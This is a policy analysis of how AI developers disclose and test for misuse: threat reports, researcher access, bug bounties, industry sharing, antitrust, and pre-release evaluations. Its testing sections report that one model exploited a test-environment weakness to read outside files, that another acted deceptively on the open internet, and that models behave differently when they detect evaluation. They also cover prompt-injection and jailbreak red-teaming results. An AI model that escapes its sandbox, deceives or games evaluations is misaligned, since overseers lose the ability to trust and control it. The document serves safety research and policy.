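A developer could limit the risk by sharing only the conversations of accounts it had banned for misuse, as Twitter and Meta did with posts. This would leave out most ordinary users, but the data would still include the threat actors' victims. The scammers in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case had ChatGPT write daily reports on the men they were defrauding, and the men never agreed to appear in a dataset. Some banned users may also be innocent. Vetted access seems safer than public release for such data.

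Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Using GPT-4 to score the answers, they estimated that the model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The training cost $300. A developer that worries about rivals copying its model will not want to publish millions of its outputs. Usage data could also embarrass a company by showing that its safeguards work less well than it had promised. This is a much weaker argument for secrecy, because independent researchers would want to find out how well the safeguards work.

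### Joint research before the threat reports

Researchers can also take part in the work. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it released in stages, smallest first, because it was worried about misuse. It gave researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin early access to larger versions. The Cornell team tested whether readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, and the Middlebury team studied how extremists might adapt the model. OpenAI also searched public forums for discussion of harmful uses and, as Nicholas notes, found none. The partners could study what GPT-2 made possible but had hardly any real misuse to investigate.

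OpenAI's next large collaboration was with the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET. In October 2021, the three organizations held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), examined how language models might change propaganda and what could be done about it. Goldstein began the project at Stanford and finished it at CSET. Katerina Sedova also contributed at CSET, and Matthew Gentzel worked on the project as a contractor for OpenAI. The authors warned that their backgrounds might bias them, since several worked for AI developers.

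One example from Goldstein and colleagues combines expertise on propaganda with expertise on language models. They took the most retweeted post from a campaign in Ghana backed by the Internet Research Agency, which was available because Twitter had released it in 2020. They then gave a language model a few example tweets and had it write a new one to accompany the same link. They concluded that models could already match the short posts used in real operations.

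They organised their predictions under three headings that disinformation researchers often use: actors (the people behind an operation), behaviours (the techniques these people use to deceive) and content (what they publish). An operation may be deceptive in only one of these respects. For example, fake accounts can spread an accurate article.

The predictions rested partly on a simple cost calculation. Suppose an operator pays staff an hourly wage *w*, and a person can write *H* posts an hour or review *R* posts written by a model. Each post written by hand then costs *w/H*. If a fraction *p* of the model's posts are usable, staff have to review 1/*p* posts on average to find a usable one, so each usable post costs (*c* + *w/R*)/*p*, where *c* is the cost of generating a post. When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as *R/H* is greater than 1/*p*. If one post in five is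 usable, for instance, the operator saves money when a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Models now produce usable text far more reliably than they did in 2023, and some operators, such as LKM, seem to barely review it.

### How the predictions have fared

Goldstein and colleagues described most of their scenarios as plausible futures, not firm forecasts, but they were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of a pro-Russian campaign, notes that researchers have since documented this use at scale.

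The report predicted that cheaper propaganda would attract more actors and that commercial firms would play a larger part. Published cases fit this prediction, including companies such as LKM and the Turkish seller of an election-manipulation platform, and the lone operator in Bangladesh. But influence-for-hire firms were already spreading before 2023, and nobody has a complete count from before or after that year, so the cases don't show how much of the growth is due to AI.

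The authors also predicted new behaviours, particularly personalised conversations with individual targets. This has happened too, for example when operators used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live chats. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds evidence from interviews with 72 people who work on the subject in Taiwan and India. Some described how propagandists use AI to tailor messages to narrow audiences. Others described "AIPasta", in which AI rewords the same message many times so that it seems to come from many different people.

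AIPasta is close to the content that Goldstein and colleagues expected in their 2023 report. They also thought that models would make influence operations harder to find by varying the wording, because investigators had often caught operations whose accounts posted identical text. This second prediction has held up less well. AI has made it harder to catch an operation by looking for copied text, but it has given investigators other evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* examined articles from CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, and found leaked prompts and repetitive text, both of which pointed to AI. Operators who use a hosted model also reveal their plans to its developer.

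The report was also only partly right about labour. Russian operators had been caught after their invented journalists plagiarised each other, and again after they hired real freelancers who became suspicious. The report expected language models to let propagandists avoid both risks. The Iranian group behind "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT to make its invented journalists fluent in English. But the Russians behind "Dark Clark" still paid real researchers, and their operation was rated higher on the Breakout Scale.

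Goldstein and colleagues then considered how to stop AI-assisted propaganda. They reasoned that it can succeed only if someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the output reaches an audience, and the audience is receptive. This gives defenders four stages at which to intervene:

| Stage | Example from the 2023 report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers train it on specially marked data so that its output is easier to detect | Hostile states can build their own models |
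| Access to the model | Providers restrict how customers may use it | Propagandists can switch to models they can download freely |
| Distribution | Social media platforms and AI providers work together to identify AI-generated posts | Neither has all the evidence |
| Belief | Schools and other institutions teach people to check what they read | Too much emphasis on fakes can make people distrust genuine content |

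The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish grew out of action at the second and third stages, where developers ban the accounts they find and share evidence with the platforms that carried the posts. The weakness at the second stage has also proved real. For example, the operation against the Japanese prime minister appears to have gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

In a report that OpenAI helped to produce, researchers found no measure that was feasible, effective and free of serious side effects. They put much of their hope in cooperation, and complained that academics lacked the relevant data. But OpenAI's first threat report, a year later, gave outsiders only summaries and selected examples.

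### What researchers can get now

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined outside access to six AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that some developers gave researchers cheaper access to their models or invited them to test a model before release, but none shared information about usage trends. Developers also decided who could take part, so they could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat. They recommended a programme run by an independent intermediary. As a partial example, an outside body reviews applications for Meta's Content Library.

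Outsiders have since received more material about individual cases, such as the indicators Anthropic shared in 2026. A researcher can use the list of LKM's domains to find the fake sites and study what was on them. But indicators lead to the public side of an operation, and Anthropic has kept the prompts that exposed LKM as a commercial agency. Meta's archive still operates and gives researchers the posts themselves, but it covers social media activity, not chatbot conversations.

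Without the developer's records, researchers have to infer how an operation used AI from what it publishes. *Propaganda Forensics* tried to establish from the CopyCop articles alone whether AI had written them and what class of model had done it. If the operators had used a hosted model, its developer could search its own records for matching text. Developers could run such searches for outside researchers and report the results without releasing any conversations. This is one of the options Nicholas proposed, and it seems a practical place to start.

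### When outsiders report problems to developers

Outside researchers can also give information to developers. Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, and many pay for useful reports through "bug bounty" programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined whether 264 AI companies had extended this practice to AI. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies.

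The policies that did mention AI concentrated on technical flaws. All nine that discussed unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. By contrast, only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 10 of 22 accepted reports of harmful output. In explaining these exclusions, Google said that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that such problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

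This makes some sense, because a bug bounty works best when a company can reproduce a fault, repair it and pay the person who found it, and a model's tendency to write persuasive scams doesn't fit that process. But Google's point about the user's own session doesn't account for the people who may receive the scam. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with publicly known incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such issues. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the 41% figure probably exaggerates how common these issues are relative to less visible technical failures.

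Some companies accept more than others. Anthropic runs a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and asks for reports on the safety of its models more generally. OpenAI excludes these issues from its bounties but offers a separate, unpaid way to report them. The study covered published policies, so it may have missed private programmes and companies that accept such reports without saying so.

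Researchers who look for these problems also take a legal risk, because testing a safeguard can involve breaking the developer's rules. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers might suspend researchers' accounts for this work, and that few offered an adequate appeal. The usual protection is a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. Piao and colleagues found that two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of the others. A safe harbour helps less if it covers only the technical flaws that the company wants reported.

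Social media researchers have already had this kind of trouble. Facebook shut down New York University's Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to donate data about the political ads they saw. The company said the project broke its terms of service and that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the shutdown. The commission publicly disagreed. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect AI conversations with users' consent, and to assure developers that they will not be liable for allowing the collection.

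None of these policies is really designed for someone who has found a threat actor. A journalist who notices that a propaganda site has published a chatbot's refusal message may have the first evidence of an operation, but has not discovered a security flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies set up dedicated channels for safety problems and let outside researchers study the data on harm. They consider OpenAI's threat reports a step in the right direction. For now, much depends on whether an investigator knows whom to contact, as All Eyes on Wagner did when it wrote to Anthropic.

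## The case for sharing details privately among companies and governments

Some of what investigators learn could do harm if published. Supporters of private sharing would therefore give the most useful details to the companies and governments that can act on them, and tell the public less. If a report prints a jailbreak in full, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. If it explains how investigators caught one group, other groups can learn what to avoid. Case material may also identify victims, such as the men in the "Date Bait" scammers' daily reports. If a report describes an unfinished investigation, the targets can delete their accounts and move to another service.

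*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also argues that when a developer hears about a new risk from a competitor, it can revise its own safety plans without having to discover the risk itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main arrangement of this kind among AI developers. In March 2025 it published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which reported that all of its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It then piloted the exchange among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

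- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves.
- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about possible threat actors and their methods, along with technical indicators.
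- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The members exchange this material confidentially, and the agreement limits how recipients may use it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief the Forum published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a set of jailbreaks may test its own models with them, or use them to generate training examples that correct a known weakness.

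In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. It planned to offer a wider group of organisations some tools that were "too sensitive to release publicly".

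The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at its member companies. This is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model may well work on another. But the update and the issue brief explain the agreement's rules much better than its results, and neither describes a particular fault that a member fixed or an actor that it stopped because of the sharing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, had already found it unclear how members were implementing and using the agreement.

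### Sharing, reporting and response

The May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. Suppose a developer finds that customers are using a new jailbreak to get help with hacking. Warning other developers is information sharing, which is usually voluntary and continuous, and runs in several directions. If one of those customers then breaks into a hospital's network, the developer may have to notify a public authority. The Forum calls this incident reporting, which the law usually requires once an event meets a defined threshold. Incident response means containing the attack and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

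In slides for a government workshop, the Frontier Model Forum said it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting because companies will share less if a candid warning to a competitor could trigger a legal duty to report. It also thinks that near misses and early warning signs, which may fall below the threshold for a formal report, belong in voluntary channels.

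This separation probably makes companies more candid with each other. But all six companies could know about a series of near misses while the regulator does not know about them, unless one of the companies chooses to brief it. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that month that all three had published information about such campaigns. Anthropic published the most detailed report, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts.

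Pooling evidence makes sense here because a lab that spreads its requests across several providers may look like an ordinary heavy customer to each of them. The campaigns also fit the Forum's "threats" category fairly well, since they involve unauthorised access to models. But the companies are protecting their own business, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would work as hard to share evidence about a dating scam, which harms people outside the companies.

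### American government channels

The US government has tried to build several channels for sharing information about AI threats. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on how AI companies could voluntarily share information about security incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already exchange warnings through similar centres. The AI-ISAC would be the first centre organised around a technology rather than a sector, and AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief officials.

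In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said a draft memo on the AI information-sharing centre was still moving through the government, with no timetable, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The information technology industry's existing centre had raised a similar point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which recommended sharing this information through the industry centres (ISACs) already in place.

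President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in June 2026, and the White House (2026) launched it in July. AI models can now find flaws in software faster than organisations can repair them. Gold Eagle collects reports of these flaws, checks them, removes duplicates, and passes the most urgent ones to the people who can fix them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it coordinates this work but doesn't order companies to repair anything. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government had oversold the programme, although it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

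Gold Eagle has little to do with misuse. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that organisations should still report active attacks through existing channels. If Anthropic caught a hacker using Claude to break into a ministry, it could send Gold Eagle the software flaw the hacker exploited, but the clearinghouse isn't designed to receive the hacker's prompts or account details. According to SC Media, Anthropic has separately promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, which is more relevant to misuse.

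A third channel, a government task force, may address misuse more directly. In October 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the project did not include CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that members discussed at a November 12 meeting how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters described these as possible approaches, and the task force had not adopted any rule.

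### Where influence operations fit

None of these channels clearly covers influence operations. LKM, the French agency behind the fake news sites, was a customer that asked Claude to write articles. It had not stolen access to the model, and writing articles is not among the dangerous capabilities the Forum lists. Gold Eagle deals with software, and the task force has so far mainly discussed attacks on infrastructure. Most fraud seems to fall outside these channels for the same reasons.

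The Forum has one documented link to the sharing of misuse findings. While preparing the agreement, it tried out briefings on lessons from its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and helped notify researchers at other member companies. These briefings drew attention to findings that were already public.

Developers otherwise share such evidence directly with one another and with social media companies. For instance, OpenAI warned Anthropic about the repeat offender in Kenya and made a referral to Meta in the Burke Institute case. Direct contact can be quick and specific, but it depends on investigators knowing which other company needs the information, and they may not think to contact a small developer.

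### Which details help attackers

The argument for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others:

| Detail | Who could use it for defence | What a threat actor could gain from publication |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | The model's developer, and others whose models have the same weakness | A method to copy immediately |
| How investigators detected an operation | Investigators at AI and social media companies | A list of habits to change |
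| Domains, account names and file fingerprints | Anyone who runs a network, website or newsroom | Knowledge of which assets investigators have found |
| Victims' identities | The victims, their banks and the police | Targets for another fraud |
| The general pattern of a scam | The public | Very little, since other scammers probably know it already |

The case for private sharing is clearest for jailbreaks, because only a few companies can fix the weakness while many people could exploit it. The same reasoning applies to detection methods, although investigators can describe their evidence without revealing every technique. OpenAI did this when it explained that the supposed Hong Kong consultants it had investigated wrote in Simplified Chinese.

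Indicators are different because a developer can't list in advance everyone who might need them. A hacking group's next target could be a small political party that doesn't belong to any sharing scheme. The group also learns that something has gone wrong when the developer bans its accounts, so a report published after the ban reveals less to the group than one published before. The risk of alerting the group is therefore a good reason to delay publication until the ban, but a weak reason never to publish.

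Some attackers don't need a report to learn that defenders have found their tools. The Russian-speaking espionage operator's AI agents, for example, already checked whether the malware had been detected and rebuilt it. Published fingerprints of such malware would soon be out of date, but they could still help an organisation discover an earlier break-in, and the operator would gain little from seeing them.

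Secrecy can also leave gaps. A jailbreak that the Forum's members have all blocked may still work on a model from another company. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies, according to an analysis in Just Security. The Forum plans to include other leading developers, which would narrow the gap. People who download a model and run it themselves would remain out of reach, because no provider monitors their prompts.

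The Forum's brief and progress update don't cite a case in which an attacker learned something from a threat report. The risk may still be real, since attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas. But the argument for secrecy relies mostly on reasoning about incentives, which is much more convincing for a working jailbreak than for a list of fake news sites.

### Antitrust and liability

Companies that want to share more information often say the law discourages them. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or divide up markets, and it can treat exchanging commercially sensitive information as a step towards such an agreement. The Forum's members compete with each other, so their lawyers have reason to be careful.

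In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics quoted Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". It also cited Bloomberg's finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about the copying of their models. Just Security uses this uncertainty as its main example of how antitrust fears deter useful cooperation. It adds that a company can ask the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion, but the answer often takes months.

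The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. They asked for comments on new guidance in early 2026, and the institute, which favours light regulation, requested explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. That April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American AI industry but warned against companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

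The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the government's clearinghouse, thinks these fears are largely unfounded. It points to a joint policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC distinguished technical information about cyber threats from sensitive business information such as prices. It says the agencies have held for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of this kind doesn't violate antitrust law. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, takes a milder version of this view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, which argues that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of legal protection.

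Both sides may be right about different material. A list of malicious domains contains nothing about prices or plans, so the critics seem to have the better argument there. A description of what an unreleased model can do is more sensitive, because it also reveals a coming product to competitors. Information about copying could raise another problem if several companies used it to refuse service to the same customers. Clearer guidance would help most with these harder cases.

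A larger dispute has since made the question more political. By autumn 2026, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down AI development. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An agreement to slow down would restrict what competitors produce, which is a central concern of antitrust law, so opposition to it is weak evidence about the risk of exchanging malware fingerprints.

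Companies also worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those that share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures with each other or with the government. It also offers some antitrust protection and keeps shared information confidential. But the law is due to lapse on December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted to extend its liability protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

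The Internet Governance Project doubts that renewal would achieve much, noting that participation in the government's automated system for exchanging indicators fell by 65% from its peak in 2020. By 2024, 18 federal and 87 other participants remained, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The law was in force throughout those years, so legal protection wasn't enough to make companies use this system. The figures don't show whether companies would share less without protection, because many may have exchanged information privately instead.

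Even if Congress renews the law, it might not help much with the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic describe most often. The law protects sharing information for cybersecurity purposes. That easily includes the address of a server that controls malware, but it's much less clear that it includes the name of an invented journalist. A company that shares customers' conversations about propaganda or romance scams would probably have to rely on its own terms of service and on privacy law.

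### What outsiders lose

The Forum's definition of information sharing includes researchers and civil society, but its agreement is restricted to members, and the Forum intends to extend it first to other leading AI companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, has found that disclosure is becoming more private.

Outsiders sometimes have the first evidence, as All Eyes on Wagner did in the Central African Republic case. People outside a private channel can still send tips, but they are less likely to recognise a connection if they have never seen the indicators. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers and governments need independent experts' support to understand the risks in detail.

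Private sharing also makes it harder to hold participants accountable. If a developer ignores a warning, the others may have little reason to say so publicly. Sharing with governments carries a political risk too, because companies would find accusations of censorship, like those DiResta describes, harder to answer if the public couldn't see what they and the government had exchanged.

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately first, then publishes the details once a fix is available or after a reasonable delay. Gold Eagle passes on vulnerabilities through an existing platform for this kind of coordinated disclosure. AI developers could treat jailbreaks in much the same way. An influence operation has no software fix to wait for, so the natural time to publish the indicators is soon after the developer and the social media companies have removed the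 accounts.

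## The case for testing models before release

Threat reports, shared datasets and private warnings all depend on somebody having already tried to misuse a model. Supporters of testing want developers to catch as much as they can before that point. Threat reports can also arrive late. Some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report could have been nine months old when it came out. And because these reports cover only the people the developer caught, they leave out anyone who hid their purpose well enough.

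Testing can show a developer that a model would help someone make a dangerous virus before anyone tries to use it that way. This argument for testing is strong when harms are rare and irreversible, because a developer who waits to learn from a real biological attack can't undo the damage. It is weaker for romance scams, where a developer can study the first few cases and use them to stop later ones, though the first few victims are still harmed.

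### From threat model to release

In a full misuse evaluation, the developer describes the threat, sets tasks, and runs them with and without safeguards. It then compares the results with what people can do unaided, checks them against a threshold, and decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of influence operations that shows how this works and where it gets difficult. (A system card is the document in which a developer summarises its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users.)

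The threat model describes what a dangerous user could get from the AI. Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

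Anthropic built simulated social media platforms and told the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The model could create accounts, post and track its results, while the simulation banned some accounts and limited how fast the model could act. The model had to discourage people from turning out for a particular candidate in one scenario and inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels.

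It used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. This gives an idea of what a threat actor could do after getting past the refusals. The fully trained version refused to take part in either scenario. The table gives the helpful-only versions' median scores at the hardest level, out of a maximum of 32:

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
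|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic compares the scores of Claude models with one another but gives no score for a human team, so the test doesn't measure how much the model would add to what experienced propagandists can already do.

Anthropic's biology tests come closer to a human baseline. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with the model Anthropic released in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report had scored above 3 out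 of 10 for feasibility. These time comparisons are also estimates, and a second group that worked without the model would provide better evidence.

Mythos 5.1's influence scores fell within the range that Anthropic associated with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. And Claude simulated the campaign's targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or change their minds.

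Both reasons are sensible, but the second would apply to any score. No score could have established that the model had reached Tier 2, though a low one could have suggested that it fell short. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation. Parts of Tier 2 are testable, since researchers have already run persuasion experiments with thousands of volunteers, but manipulating someone's beliefs for months without their knowledge is much harder to test ethically.

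Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the biology results. He agrees that the new model did not cross Anthropic's next threshold, and thinks the company usually makes good decisions, but he wants to know what number would have changed its conclusion. Without a clear answer, a developer can always find a reason why the latest result doesn't count. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with the Tier 2 question still open, and said it was continuing to improve its safeguards.

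### Testing what a model will agree to do

Developers also test whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. This takes fewer resources than simulating a campaign, and the results are easier to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 election-related requests that broke its rules and 300 that were harmless, basing both sets on patterns in real use. The model handled 99.67% of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations, where the tester could keep trying, it responded appropriately 90% of the time.

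The longer conversations also revealed a partial failure. A tester kept rewording a request for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing to write the list, but its refusals described how someone could put one together. Counting refusals would not have revealed this.

Results were less reassuring for agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each through its coding agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them. It refused 85.7% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer.

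Tests of this kind can show a developer that a new model is worse in some respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations. A helpful-only version of the model was also better than Opus 5 at running the simulated campaign. A threat report could reveal such a change only after people had begun to exploit it.

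A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined its models' internals. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge model found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the models' behaviour. This matters for misuse too, since Anthropic's audit of the earlier Mythos 5.1 covered cooperation with harmful requests as well as bad conduct by the model itself. If models become more careful when they notice a test, refusal rates will make them look safer than they are.

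### Red-teaming by staff, contractors and governments

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, but it also works with specialist firms and hires crowd workers through data-work platforms, partly to attack its models. OpenAI describes a similar mix of internal and external jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work.

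How much a developer learns from testing depends heavily on the attackers' skill. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested whether Anthropic's coding agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Its automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded 56.87% of the time against the same model. An additional safeguard cut that to 12.8%. Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker had a large advantage over a real one, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it was tested on. Still, the first result alone would have made the model look much safer than the second suggests.

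This exercise also revealed a problem in the safeguards. When Anthropic's cyber classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as suspicious, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. Red-teaming a complete product can catch faults that testers might miss if they examined the model alone.

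Government specialists can bring knowledge that a company lacks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. OpenAI gave the British institute:

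- prototypes of safeguards it had not released
- test models without any guardrails
- internal guidance on its safety policies
- access to the models it uses for safety monitoring.

Anthropic let both governments test Claude at different stages of development, along with its classifiers.

The American researchers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers had thought the company's other protections made these useless to an attacker, but the researchers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's AI agent about half the time. The British institute worked with OpenAI from May to August to test and improve safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, concentrating on biological misuse. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company redesigned its whole safeguard system instead of just patching the flaw.

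This is good evidence that outside red-teaming works, because the testers found faults that staff had missed or dismissed, and at least one finding led to a major redesign. But the account comes from the companies, which chose what to announce and also choose what testers can see. By September 2026, Anthropic required external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers switched on, as a security measure. It had some reason for caution, since one outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in the test environment to read files outside that environment. The requirement makes the results closer to what an ordinary customer would experience, but makes it harder for outsiders to measure what the model could do if the classifiers failed.

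### A test with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's latest models at full strength. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had put the network's design through a security review and had not deliberately planted a way in. It wanted to know whether a model could find a route through the network by itself.

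GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

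The network had no security team watching it, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. In an account of an earlier test, the AI Security Institute explained that it works this way to find the most a model can do. This matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and a similar model might one day be available to download, with nobody to enforce safeguards.

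That earlier test also showed that such work carries its own risks. The institute had given a model access to the real internet, where it behaved deceptively without anyone specifically prompting it to. The institute notified GitHub, the software platform the model had accessed, before publishing its account of the test.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, is more cautious about one of the same models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". Either way, if a developer had hired only one of them, its view of the model would have depended on which one it chose.

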